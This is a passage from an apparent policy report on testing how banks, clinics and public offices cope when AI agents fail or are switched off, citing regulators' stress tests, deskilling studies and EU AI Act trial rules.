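The Bank has therefore accepted much of what the Committee asked for, but mostly to address a different danger. The MPs wanted firms to prepare for market shocks, while the 2027 test concentrates on cyber incidents and interrupted services. Project Logos covers markets, but its traders are simulated, so it cannot test how ready any real firm is. The current system-wide exercise includes a fall in the value of AI companies, but this could hurt a bank's investments even if the bank used no AI.

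The emphasis on cyberattacks is understandable. Liz Oakes, an FPC member, has noted that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported more than 200 nationally significant incidents in 2025, up from 89 the year before. According to the trade body UK Finance's summary of the FPC's July findings, the latest models could carry out multi-stage attacks with little human help, though tests had not shown that they could reliably break into well-defended targets. In a Bank and FCA survey, 88 percent of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

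Banks' own agents should be tested as well. In the same survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), firms reported how much independence they give agents. According to Business Quarter, 80 percent of those that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46 percent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. The FPC considers that agents have had limited use in systemically important work so far. This makes it a good time for banks to measure their baseline resilience.

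### AI Live Testing

The FCA also runs AI Live Testing, a scheme in which individual firms try out AI on real customers under its supervision. The scheme is for firms that have a working prototype and expect to bring it to market soon, according to the FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026). Firms at an earlier stage can use the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox.

The first group of firms joined the FCA's live testing of AI in October 2025, and the second began testing in April 2026. Investment International's *FCA selects firms for second cohort to live test AI applications* lists the eight members of the second group: Barclays, Lloyds Banking Group (through its Scottish Widows business), UBS, Experian, GoCardless, Aereve, Coadjute and Palindrome. They are testing AI for investment guidance, credit score information, identity and money-laundering checks, and payments made by agents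 (Retail Banker International, 2026). Advai, a London company that specialises in AI testing, helps them check their risk management and plan how to monitor the systems once they are live.

On its *AI Live Testing* (2025) page, the FCA promises an evaluation of the scheme in the first quarter of 2027, so there are no published findings yet. The FCA (2026) also said it would publish a report on good and poor practice by the end of 2026.

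The scheme is closer to a supervised pilot than to a stress test. It should help the FCA learn how agents behave with real customers, which the Bank's desk exercises cannot show. But the participants are volunteers with fairly mature products, so good results would reveal little about a firm that skipped the scheme and launched in a hurry. Testing firms one at a time would also miss a fault that affected all of them at once. The FCA could learn more from the payment trials by having a firm disconnect its agent halfway through some small payments, then checking whether every recipient was paid exactly once.

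### Shared suppliers

In October 2026, Reuters reported that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). Three US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. A senior executive at a large European bank worried about major damage to banking and markets within six months. These accounts come from unnamed sources, but they fit the Bank of England's published warnings.

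The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), published the same month, offers a useful way to organise these worries. It examines how quickly firms can close security gaps, what they share with other firms, how much authority their agents have, and whether they can trust their systems after a failure. The regulator wrote it with the Cambridge Digital Innovation and Regulation Initiative, and says the paper is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of policy.

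It warns that a bank with several direct suppliers may still depend on a single model, cloud or identity service behind them. Suppose a bank has a main agent and a backup from another company, and each is unavailable 1 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. If half of each one's downtime comes from a cloud provider they share, both will be down at the same time for at least 44 hours a year, and the backup will give the bank much less protection than it thinks it has.

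A bank can ask its suppliers what they depend on, but it cannot easily find out how many other banks share those dependencies. Supervisors can find this out, which is a strong argument for designating critical suppliers. In the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee was still stressing the importance of putting the designation regime into operation. The November edition warned that common technologies and providers were deepening the connections between financial firms.

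Banks can also make a shared failure worse by protecting themselves. It is sensible for one bank to disconnect from a payment system it suspects is compromised, but if six large banks disconnect within the same hour, their customers can no longer pay one another. The Bank's 2024 test found that firms needed to understand disconnection better so that they could keep the safer connections open.

Security updates create a similar conflict. The July report notes that AI is finding software weaknesses faster, so firms have to install fixes more often, and each fix can cause a disruption. According to UK Finance, Anthropic alone had identified 23,019 possible weaknesses in open-source software and disclosed 1,596 of them. If a bank installs each fix in stages over a week, some machines stay vulnerable until the week ends, but installing it everywhere overnight risks a failure on every machine at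 once. For urgent fixes, a bank could keep the stages but shorten them to an hour or two, with automatic rollback.

### Authority and half-finished payments

The Dubai paper distinguishes between controlling an agent's permitted actions and controlling the outcome. Suppose a company lets an agent move up to £10,000 at a time between its accounts. The agent makes 30 transfers, all within the limit, and empties the payroll account the day before payday. A conventional program could prevent this by refusing any transfer that would leave less in the account than the wages due.

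Business Quarter reports that banks will also need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. The FPC considers it unresolved who should compensate a customer when an automated transaction goes wrong. Some institutions already restrict outside agents' access to customers' accounts.

Suppose an AI agent fails while paying an £800 invoice. Its task is to check the invoice, send the payment instruction and record the result. If it stops after sending the instruction but before recording it, its notes will not show whether the money went out. When it restarts, it may pay the invoice again. If it instead assumes that the payment went through, but the instruction was lost, the supplier will not be paid.

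Payment software commonly prevents duplicate payments by giving each payment a unique reference before sending it. If the same reference arrives twice, the receiving system ignores the second instruction. An AI agent can defeat this protection because it chooses its own steps and may give a second attempt at the same payment a new reference. The bank should therefore have a conventional program create the reference, for example from the invoice number, and not let the model change it.

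After an outage, the bank compares its records with those of the payment system and sorts the interrupted payments into completed, not sent and unknown. It can safely send the unsent payments, but has to hold the unknown ones until the payment system or the recipient's bank confirms what happened. Staff also need to check what the agent told people, since it may have assured a customer that an interrupted payment had gone through.

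The Dubai paper treats this work as part of *trusted recovery*, which means restoring operations "with confidence in identities, systems, data and transaction records". A service that is running again may still be using wrong data. If a faulty agent altered account records for three days before anyone noticed, yesterday's backup contains the errors too, and the bank has to find out when they began. An impact tolerance can discourage this checking, because a bank with 20 minutes left before its limit will be tempted to restart before checking its data. The bank should decide in advance which checks it will never skip, even if completing them means missing the limit.

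### A scenario: a faulty update on payday

The invented scenario below combines these problems. Banks A and B use fraud-review agents built on the same company's model. Bank C buys its agent from a fraud software firm and does not know that the agent is built on that model too. Bank D's agent uses a different model. The test takes place on paper and in test environments, and participants learn of each event only when it happens.

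| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:00 | The supplier updates its model. The new version mistakes many payments to first-time recipients for fraud. It responds at normal speed, so no technical alarm sounds. |
| 8:00 | It is the last payday before Christmas, and payments run at twice the usual rate. At each of the three banks, the agent starts holding 2,000 legitimate payments an hour. |
| 9:30 | Customers flood the phone lines. Some people's AI assistants keep resending payments that have not arrived. Others start moving money to Bank D. |
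| 11:00 | Banks A, B and C switch their agents off. Each has 500 payments in an unknown state. |
| 12:00 | The supplier offers the previous version of the model. Bank B discovers that its backup agent also uses the faulty one. |
| 15:00 | Solicitors warn that dozens of house purchases will collapse unless the money arrives within the hour. |

Assume Bank A has the same staff and tolerance as the bank in the first example. In a clean outage on a day this busy, it would have 5 hours and 49 minutes before exceeding its tolerance. Here it already has a queue of 6,000 payments when it switches the agent off at 11:00. Staff work through the oldest 2,000 by 13:00, but by then the next payment has waited four hours, so Bank A exceeds its tolerance two hours after it starts to respond.

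The bank can then compare remedies. If it had noticed the fault and switched the agent off at 9:00, it would have reached its limit at about 13:55. If it had noticed at 11:00 but doubled its reviewers at once, it would have reached its limit at about 16:40. Extra reviewers help more in this example, although earlier detection would also have stopped the agent from wrongly holding another 4,000 payments. Other figures could change which remedy helps more.

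The supervisor would measure:

| Measurement | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Time from the update to the first alert, and to the decision to switch off | Whether the bank monitors what its agent decides as well as how fast it responds |
| Age of the oldest legitimate payment waiting | Whether the bank stays within its tolerance |
| Payments reviewed by hand each hour, and the share judged wrongly | Real fallback capacity, including mistakes made in a hurry |
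| Unknown payments that end up paid once, twice or not at all | Whether the bank can recover half-finished work |
| Urgent payments missed, and customers given temporary credit | How much harm the bank prevented despite the delay |
| Checks completed before restarting the agent | Whether the recovery was trusted or merely fast |
| Time before each bank learned that others had the same fault | Whether information travels between competitors |
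| Total value of late payments at all four banks | Whether the payment system as a whole stayed within the FPC's tolerance |

The third measurement depends on how well staff have kept their skills, which "Measuring whether an institution can cope without its AI" covers. Each bank should write down its pass marks before the test begins.

The supervisor should then rerun the scenario with Bank A receiving the update a day before Banks B and C. If Bank A detects the fault and warns the others, two of the three failures never happen. Such a warning could be shared through the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, which the Bank of England set up in July for regulators and financial institutions with access to advanced models. Spreading updates over several days would delay security fixes for the last banks to receive them, so suppliers would need a faster route for those fixes.

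### Guesses and rehearsed answers

Breeden writes that scenarios are particularly valuable because the future of AI's abilities and use is so uncertain. Supervisors need to explore a range of failures because they cannot forecast the next one. This reasoning responds to the objection that every event in that timetable is invented and the next real failure will be different.

This reply works well for operational failures. A bank whose agent is unavailable for six hours faces much the same queue whether the cause is a bad update, a cyberattack or a fire at a data centre, so a scenario with the wrong cause can still reveal the shortage of reviewers. The reply is weaker for markets, because how far prices fall when thousands of trading agents react to the same news depends on how those agents behave, and a wrong guess about that could make the result misleading. Project Logos may be able to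 narrow the range of guesses before the Bank asks firms to prepare for one of them.

Another objection is that firms prepare for the test. A bank that knows in March that it will face a cloud failure in October can put its best people on duty and rehearse its response. This is partly welcome, because rehearsal prepares the bank for a real failure. The Bank of England also reduces the incentive to look good by treating these tests as exploratory. Firms take part voluntarily and in rotation, and the Bank publishes general themes, so a firm can admit a weakness without it becoming public. The Bank's other framework, CBEST, uses intelligence about real attackers to test firms' security, and Business Quarter reports that the Bank is updating it to reflect what attackers can now do.

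The same features also have drawbacks. A firm with poor fallback arrangements can decline to take part, and customers cannot find out how their own bank did. Supervisors could keep the results private but require any bank whose agents can release payments to take part. They could also announce the month of a test without revealing what would fail.

The schedule is harder to defend, because models can change well before the findings come out. The 2026 test started in April, and firms will receive its findings more than a year later. If the 2027 test takes as long, the first findings on frontier AI will appear in 2028. OpenAI started changing the models behind Dots within about two months of launch, and a bank's supplier may change its models just as quickly. A large exercise every year or two is still worthwhile for problems that involve many institutions. Between exercises, each bank could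 switch its agent off for one quiet hour after every major model update, count the payments its staff clear, and recalculate how long an outage it could survive.

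## Measuring whether an institution can cope without its AI

A bank can switch off its AI agent for an hour to see how well its staff work without it. To find out whether they have got worse, the bank also needs a measure of how well they worked before it introduced the agent. Much of the evidence on whether people's skills decline after they start using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera.

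### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

At the end of 2021, four clinics in Poland began using AI software that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy. The software does part of a task that doctors used to do alone, though it is not an agent, since it takes no actions. As part of a trial, the clinics used it on some days and not on others, so the same doctors also kept working without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after.

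The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged about 28 years of experience.

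After the software arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the colonoscopies they did with its help and 22.4 percent of those they did without it. The rate before the software arrived was 28.4 percent, higher than even the aided rate, although that difference was not statistically significant. A clinic without the earlier records would have compared only the two later rates and concluded that AI had raised detection by about three points.

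### Other explanations for the fall

The clinics also became much busier, performing 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. This was mainly because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, said the heavier workload alone could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors would lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits.

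Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower. Chance may have exaggerated the fall, because the two clinics with the highest starting rates fell furthest, as they would if those rates had been unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the growths doctors missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones.

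The 25.3 percent detection rate with AI is another reason for doubt. Across 20 randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about eight points on average. If the Polish doctors had only become less watchful on days without the software, their detection rate on days with it should have been well above 28.4 percent. A change that affected every day, such as in the workload or the mix of patients, would explain why it was not. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI looked good in earlier trials partly because doctors in the comparison groups were doing worse than usual.

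A slower rollout could have helped settle this. All four clinics introduced the software within three weeks, shortly before the screening programme stopped. If two had waited until spring, they would have gone through the same disruption without AI, and a similar fall there would have suggested another cause. An institution that releases an agent in stages can make this comparison with little extra effort, as long as it also takes measurements at the sites still waiting.

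### Later studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors in Norway. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
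| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors had a higher detection rate while they had the software. Neither group's rate after using it differed significantly from its rate before. But the result for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23 percent, so the study does not rule out a decline nearly as large as the Polish one. The software had also not improved the experienced doctors' detection, which may mean they never relied on it much.

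The doctors in the Norwegian study had stopped using AI altogether, while those in the Polish study still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. The Polish study is more relevant to an institution planning for outages, because staff will have been relying on their AI agent until it fails.

A three-year Japanese study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who had already found adenomas in at least a quarter of patients kept improving in colonoscopies without AI, and the others showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but notes that the study was done at a single centre by a team that included the software's developers. Doctors may also improve over three years for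 reasons unrelated to AI.

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, calls the findings on deskilling inconsistent. *Augmentation or erosion*, published a month later, searched more widely across medicine and found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Doctors may well lose skills by using AI, but nobody has shown how often or how much. An institution therefore cannot take a figure from these studies and has to measure its own staff.

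van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, argue that some loss of skill is acceptable. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, as they did with calculators and autopilots. This becomes unsafe if the institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend recording performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. In reply, the Polish team wrote that it had designed its study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

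The skills an institution needs to preserve depend largely on whether the work can wait. A clinic can postpone a routine colonoscopy until its software works again, but staff on a hospital phone line have to help a caller with chest pain immediately.

### What a baseline should record

A hypothetical city office used to employ 40 clerks to decide requests for housing support. It now has an agent and 15 clerks, and has moved the other 25 to different jobs.

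| Measurement | Before the agent | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Normal output | 400 requests a day | 400 requests a day |
| Wrong decisions in a random sample | 2% | 1% |
| Output without the agent | 10 per clerk, 400 in total | 8 per clerk, 120 in total |
| Time to notice a fault | 1 day | 5 days |
| Time to restore service after a breakdown | 4 hours | 3 days |
| Who has authority to stop the system | The duty manager | Only the supplier, on request |

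The last four rows show that a failure would now last longer and do more damage. A routine performance report might include only the first two rows, which would suggest that the office was performing better than ever.

How long an office takes to notice a fault can matter more than how long an outage lasts. Suppose the agent handles 300 requests a day and begins to misread one kind of income. If the office notices after one day, clerks have 300 decisions to recheck, but after five days they have 1,500. At eight decisions per clerk per day, rechecking 1,500 would take all 15 clerks more than 12 days, even if they did no other work.

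Authority over the agent is easy to record, but also easy to get wrong. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) points out that detecting a problem is of limited use if nobody has the authority to pause the system or redirect a case. It also warns about teams in which one specialist handles every difficult case, since such a team looks well coordinated until that person is away. The office should therefore record who can stop the agent outside working hours and how many people can correct its harder mistakes.

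The Polish study suggests three further precautions. The office should record its workload and mix of cases, so that it does not mistake a change in either for a loss of skill. It should measure for longer than three months, so that one unusual quarter does not become the standard. It should also collect enough cases to detect a decline. A clinic would need roughly 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Each Polish clinic had only about 200 in the first period, so none could have reliably detected such a fall from its own records.

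### Planting errors and removing the agent

Some of these measurements require a test. Liu and colleagues propose trials in which researchers introduce controlled AI errors and record whether staff detect them, how long human help takes to arrive, and how long the team needs to restore acceptable performance. In another condition, the researchers would temporarily remove the tool and check whether work continues safely. They would also randomly assign some staff to an added safeguard, such as having to think through a case before accepting the AI's advice.

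"Staged Release and Resilience Testing for AI Agents in Human Institutions" does not report a trial of whether an institution can cope without its AI, but it cites experiments on parts of that question. Physicians interpreting chest X-rays became less accurate when they received wrong advice, whether or not they believed it came from an AI. In an experiment with 199 people, designs that made users think harder about an AI's recommendations reduced overreliance, although participants liked them less.

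In the housing office, researchers could invent 20 applicants and plant one wrong decision in each file. A separate program would stop these decisions from leading to payments or letters. Suppose the clerks catch 16 of the 20, or 80 percent, and find 40 real errors in the same month. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the agent made about 50 and the clerks missed about ten. With only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be from about 58 to 92 percent, so the clerks may have missed from about four to 28 real errors. For a useful estimate, the office would need to plant more errors over several months and make them as hard to spot as real ones.

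Clerks should know that such tests take place, but not when. If they expected a planted error every morning, they would check more carefully than usual, and the office would overestimate how well it catches real ones.

Each day the office could have clerks process 20 routine requests without the agent's help while the agent processes the same requests in shadow mode. This would keep clerks in practice at making decisions, which is a different skill from checking finished ones, as physicians do in Utah's prescription trial. Within a month, the office would also have about 400 cases on which to compare the clerks with the agent. If each clerk handles ten requests a day, the exercise would take two clerks' time.

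Practice also has to continue. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis of 37 studies of workplace resilience training, in which the average benefit was 0.26 standard deviations soon after the training but only 0.07 at later follow-up. Those programmes trained people to handle pressure in general, so the figures may not apply to clerical skills, but they are a reason not to rely on a single course.

### How long a backlog lasts

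Suppose the housing office's agent fails for three days. If the 15 clerks can still handle ten requests each per day, they complete 150 of the 400 that arrive daily. The backlog grows by 250 a day and reaches 750. When the agent returns, the office can handle 450 requests a day, only 50 more than arrive, so it needs 15 working days to clear the backlog.

In general, for an outage of *T* days with *a* requests arriving each day, staff output of *s* and restored capacity of *c*:

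days to clear the backlog = *T*(*a* − *s*)/(*c* − *a*)

If the agent supplied all the restored capacity, a loss of skill among the clerks would make little difference. At eight requests per clerk, the backlog would be 840 requests, and the office would clear it in 17 days. If the agent could handle only 300 requests a day and the clerks supplied the other 150, a loss of skill would both enlarge the backlog and slow the recovery.

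| Requests per clerk per day | Staff output without the agent | Backlog after three days | Capacity once the agent returns | Days to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 750 | 450 | 15 |
| 9 | 135 | 795 | 435 | 23 |
| 8 | 120 | 840 | 420 | 42 |
| 7 | 105 | 885 | 405 | 177 |

A 20 percent fall in staff output nearly triples the recovery time, because it uses up most of the office's spare capacity. Mistakes have a similar effect. If clerks keep up their speed during the outage but have to redo one in five decisions, the backlog again reaches 840.

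Adding a few staff helps just as much. Suppose clerks handle eight requests a day, and the office brings back five former clerks when the agent returns. If each former clerk still handles ten a day, the office clears the backlog in 12 days instead of 42. A list of people who have done the job before, and who practise it occasionally, may be the cheapest fallback.

A backlog can last for weeks even though nobody waits very long. With 840 requests waiting and a capacity of 420 a day, a new request waits about two days, which is within a three-day impact tolerance. The greater danger is a second failure. If the agent stopped for another three days after ten days of recovery, the backlog would reach 1,480 and a new request would wait about three and a half days. An office that measured only waiting times after the first failure would not have realised that another could push it past its tolerance.

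### Measuring a country's capacity

The housing office can bring back former clerks, but that may not be possible if the same failure hits every office in the city. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to assess how well a whole country could withstand harm from advanced AI. They divide the question into three parts:

- *Vulnerability* covers the background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
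- *Coping capacity* is what a society can use to respond and recover straight after a shock, such as emergency teams and stocks of medicine.
- *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term measures that make harm less likely or less severe, such as training more cybersecurity specialists.

None of these can be observed directly, so the framework uses measurable stand-ins called *indicators*, such as hospital beds per person for the capacity of the health system. The prototype covers AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-enabled chemical or biological attacks. It does not cover failures of AI agents, though Gandhi and colleagues suggest adding overreliance and loss of skill later. The same three parts would work for the housing office. Its vulnerability is that an agent does most of the work, its coping capacity is 120 requests a day, and its adaptive capacity includes the daily practice and the list of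 former clerks.

A trial of the framework used public data on Australia. The country had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. About 30 percent of businesses with at least ten employees had experienced a cyberattack, compared with an OECD average of just under 20 percent. The trial suggested that Australia could improve its medical stockpiles, its screening of orders for dangerous materials and its government cybersecurity.

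Gandhi and colleagues did not attempt an overall score for Australia, and they found the separate figures hard to interpret because they had not defined adequate resilience or collected the same data for other countries. The clinic would have the same problem without its earlier records. A second assessment of Australia a few years later would partly solve it. The researchers also had trouble finding recent data, and some of their substitute measures are weak. For example, they used the number of software developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in place of the number of cybersecurity professionals.

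### Microsoft's public documents

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapt the framework to assess how a company that supplies AI agents affects other people's ability to withstand failures. Their version has 16 indicators, based largely on expert recommendations for managing the risks of agents. Four concern vulnerability, such as how much agents may do without approval. Four concern coping, such as whether people can halt an agent and whether the company repairs the harm it causes. Eight concern adaptation, including incident reporting and testing by outsiders.

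As a trial, the researchers searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and sorted 142 relevant passages by indicator. Coverage was strongest for safety features that are also products, such as security tools and agent identities with limited permissions. It was weaker where a promise could cost the company money. Microsoft described software that blocks risky actions, but they found no commitment to an emergency shutdown. The documents generally used "remediation" to mean fixing a security problem, not compensating people harmed by an agent. Many high-risk uses led to an internal review rather than a ban, and guidance on safe use often made customers responsible.

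The documents also promoted a progression from AI assistants to highly autonomous "digital workers". Simons and colleagues say this adds to society's vulnerability, because failures can affect more people when such agents are widely used. That seems right about exposure, but a full assessment would also count the failures that agents prevent. For example, an agent that halves an office's error rate makes the office less fragile in that respect, even though the office now depends on it more.

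The study cannot establish what Microsoft does in practice. The company may have an emergency shutdown that it has never written about, or a published safeguard that nobody uses. The study also covers only one company, which cannot represent an industry, and the researchers have not yet checked whether other people would sort the passages the same way.

### Do the indicators measure paperwork?

A United Nations agency's cybersecurity index puts Australia in its top tier, "role-modelling", but in the same year only 15 percent of Australian government bodies met the country's own cybersecurity requirements. A country can evidently have excellent policies that most of its government bodies do not follow.

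In the Microsoft study, risk thresholds had the most matching passages of any indicator, with 25. Yet the documents did not prohibit releasing a model in the highest risk category, which would only receive further review. Error remediation had 15 passages, but the documents contained no commitment to compensate people. Counting passages would therefore have ranked two of Microsoft's weaker areas among its strongest. Simons and colleagues avoided this by reading each passage for what it committed the company to do, and an automated version of the method covering hundreds of companies would have to do the same.

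Paperwork still has some value. A customer can't hold a supplier to a practice unless the supplier has promised it in writing, and reading 21 documents takes much less work than testing a company's agents. The problem arises when a government or a buyer treats the documents as proof that an institution could cope.

Simons and colleagues suggest testing whether companies that score well have fewer or less severe incidents. That would help, but companies that report honestly would appear to have more incidents than those that hide them. Drills would be a fairer test. Suppose a government asked 20 offices with detailed continuity plans and 20 without them to switch off their agents for the same morning. If the offices with plans handled no more requests and made no fewer mistakes, the government should measure what staff can do without the agents instead of counting plans.

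### Who should pay for resilience?

A more fundamental criticism is that talk of resilience excuses developers. Simons and colleagues acknowledge that using the word can make new technology seem inevitable and shift responsibility to the people who have to adjust to it. Technology companies have used the word in promotional material, including material opposing regulation. Two of the four people who wrote the country framework were working at Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub at the time. That is a reason to take the criticism seriously, though it does not make the framework wrong.

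The burden of coping with AI failures can shift from the supplier to other people. San Francisco's firefighters had to move stalled driverless taxis they had neither bought nor approved. In the housing office, the supplier collects its fee every month, while the city pays for the two clerks' worth of daily practice. Applicants wait longer when the agent fails.

Some failures will happen however careful developers are. A family that needs housing support this week gains little from knowing that the supplier was at fault. Gandhi and colleagues also cite an argument that controls on the most advanced models will become less effective as training costs fall and more developers release powerful systems without safeguards. If that is right, a country that relied only on developers to prevent failures would be badly exposed to the least careful of them.

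Both arguments can be right, because the people best placed to prepare for a failure don't have to be the people who pay for it. Only the office can keep its clerks in practice, but its contract could require the supplier to cover part of the cost, compensate the city for each day of outage, and give notice before changing the model. The supplier could also provide logs that help clerks find bad decisions, and let the duty manager stop the agent without asking permission.

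The agent freed 25 clerks for other work, so the city can easily spare two clerks' time to stay prepared for outages. A small clinic that replaced half of one receptionist's job has much less staff time to spare, even though its patients need a working phone line just as much. A regulator may need to set minimum terms for such buyers, since a small clinic cannot negotiate much with a company the size of Microsoft. A supplier that had to pay for outages would also have a stronger reason to prevent them.

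## Rules for gradual deployment in the European Union, Singapore and the United States

A clinic too small to negotiate with its AI agent's supplier depends on whatever rules its government has written. The European Union has detailed laws on trials of risky AI systems. Singapore publishes voluntary guidance for organisations that use agents, and the US government has an agreement with six AI companies.

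### Two ways to run a trial in Europe

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive purposes that the Act lists, such as hiring or deciding who gets public benefits. A company can test a high-risk system before selling it, either in a regulatory sandbox or in real-world conditions outside one.

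In a sandbox (Articles 57 to 59), the company and a national authority agree on a plan for developing and testing the system over a limited time. The plan may include tests on real people. The authority advises the company, supervises the work and can suspend it if nobody finds a way to reduce a serious risk. Unlike Utah's contracts, which waive state rules, an EU sandbox leaves most of the Act's requirements in place. The main legal benefit is protection from fines under the Act if the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. The company remains liable for any harm it causes.

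The EU amended these rules in July through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation lets the European Commission's AI Office run an additional sandbox for systems whose model and product come from the same company, as Muse's do. The Office must give priority to smaller companies, although few of them build their own general-purpose models.

Outside a sandbox, the company runs the test itself under *Article 60*, with less help from the authority and more conditions:

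1. **An approved plan.** The company describes the test's aims, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring. A national authority must approve the plan and the test. If it does not answer within 30 days, the company can treat both as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
2. **A time limit.** The test may last no longer than it needs to, and at most six months. The company can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority first.
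3. **Consent.** Participants must freely agree beforehand, after learning what the test involves. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it.
4. **Oversight.** Qualified people at the company and at the organisation using the system must supervise the test, and they need the authority to do so.
5. **Reversal.** People must be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
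6. **Incident reporting.** The company must report serious incidents to the authority. It must also reduce the danger immediately, or else suspend or end the test.

These conditions control how a company runs a test, but not how well the system must perform. The approval can also be a weak safeguard, because an overworked authority could let a trial begin without anybody reading the plan.

The Omnibus extended this route to AI in products such as medical devices. For cars, aircraft and machinery, each country may write its own framework for real-world tests. These frameworks must include the conditions on time, consent, oversight and incidents, but the Omnibus does not require the one on reversal, presumably because physical actions such as a car's turn cannot be undone.

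### A hard case: screening benefit claims

Suppose a national benefits office wants to test an agent that reads claims, compares them with tax records, asks for missing documents, and approves or refuses payment. The office expects 10,000 claims during a six-month trial.

Consent is difficult because claimants depend on the office. A woman who needs the money for rent may agree because she fears that refusing will count against her. The consent rule, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, requires clear information about the test, but information does not remove that fear. It is also unclear what refusing without detriment means here. If the agent answers in two days and clerks take five weeks, a claimant who refuses waits much longer for her money, even though the clerks are no slower than before. The office could make an early part-payment to every applicant, whether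 or not they consent.

A claim may also include the wages of a partner who never signed anything. The Act defines a subject as someone who participates in the test, so it is unclear whether the partner must consent. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* includes an exception to the consent rule only for law enforcement.

Asking for consent can also skew the error rate that the trial measures. Suppose 7,000 of the claims are simple and 3,000 are complicated, and the agent makes errors on 1 percent of the simple ones and 8 percent of the complicated ones. Its error rate over all 10,000 would be 3.1 percent. If 80 percent of people with simple claims agree to take part but only 40 percent of people with complicated ones do, the trial will cover 5,600 simple claims and 1,200 complicated ones, and the office will measure an error rate of 2.2 percent. The office can correct for this by reporting each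 kind of claim separately, as long as enough people with complicated claims take part.

Reversing the agent's mistakes is harder still. If the agent wrongly refuses a family, the office can overturn the decision and pay what it owes, but it can't give back a flat that the family lost in the meantime. A wrong approval is also hard to reverse, because the family may have spent the money by the time the office asks for it back. If the agent asks for a document that a claimant can't get, the claimant may give up, leaving the office with no decision to reverse.

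A safer trial would let the agent approve claims but not refuse them. If it recommended refusing 20 percent of the 6,800 claims in the trial, clerks would have to decide 1,360, about 52 a week. They should do so without seeing its recommendation. The office could also phone anyone who stops replying and write off overpayments that the agent caused. These measures would probably satisfy the reversal condition, but the office would learn little about how the agent behaves when it can refuse claims on its own.

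The time limit on a trial makes it harder to learn the results of appeals. If appeals take eight months, a six-month trial will end before the first one is decided. Even a trial extended to a year would have appeal results only for claims from its first four months.

The office could avoid many of these problems by first running the agent on last year's claims in a sandbox, where nobody's payment would depend on the result. However, WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) calls it a "particularly challenging condition" that processing personal data in a sandbox may not lead to decisions affecting the people concerned. Read literally, this would prevent the office from paying a family just because the agent had found that clerks wrongly refused them. A clerk would need separate grounds to reopen the file. Old claims also cannot show how people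 respond to the agent's questions.

### After the trial

Before selling a high-risk system, a supplier must have it assessed against the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, including benefits, the supplier does the assessment itself. The supplier therefore largely controls the full release, although a public authority controls the start of a six-month trial. The Act does not require the supplier to sell to one office before selling to many.

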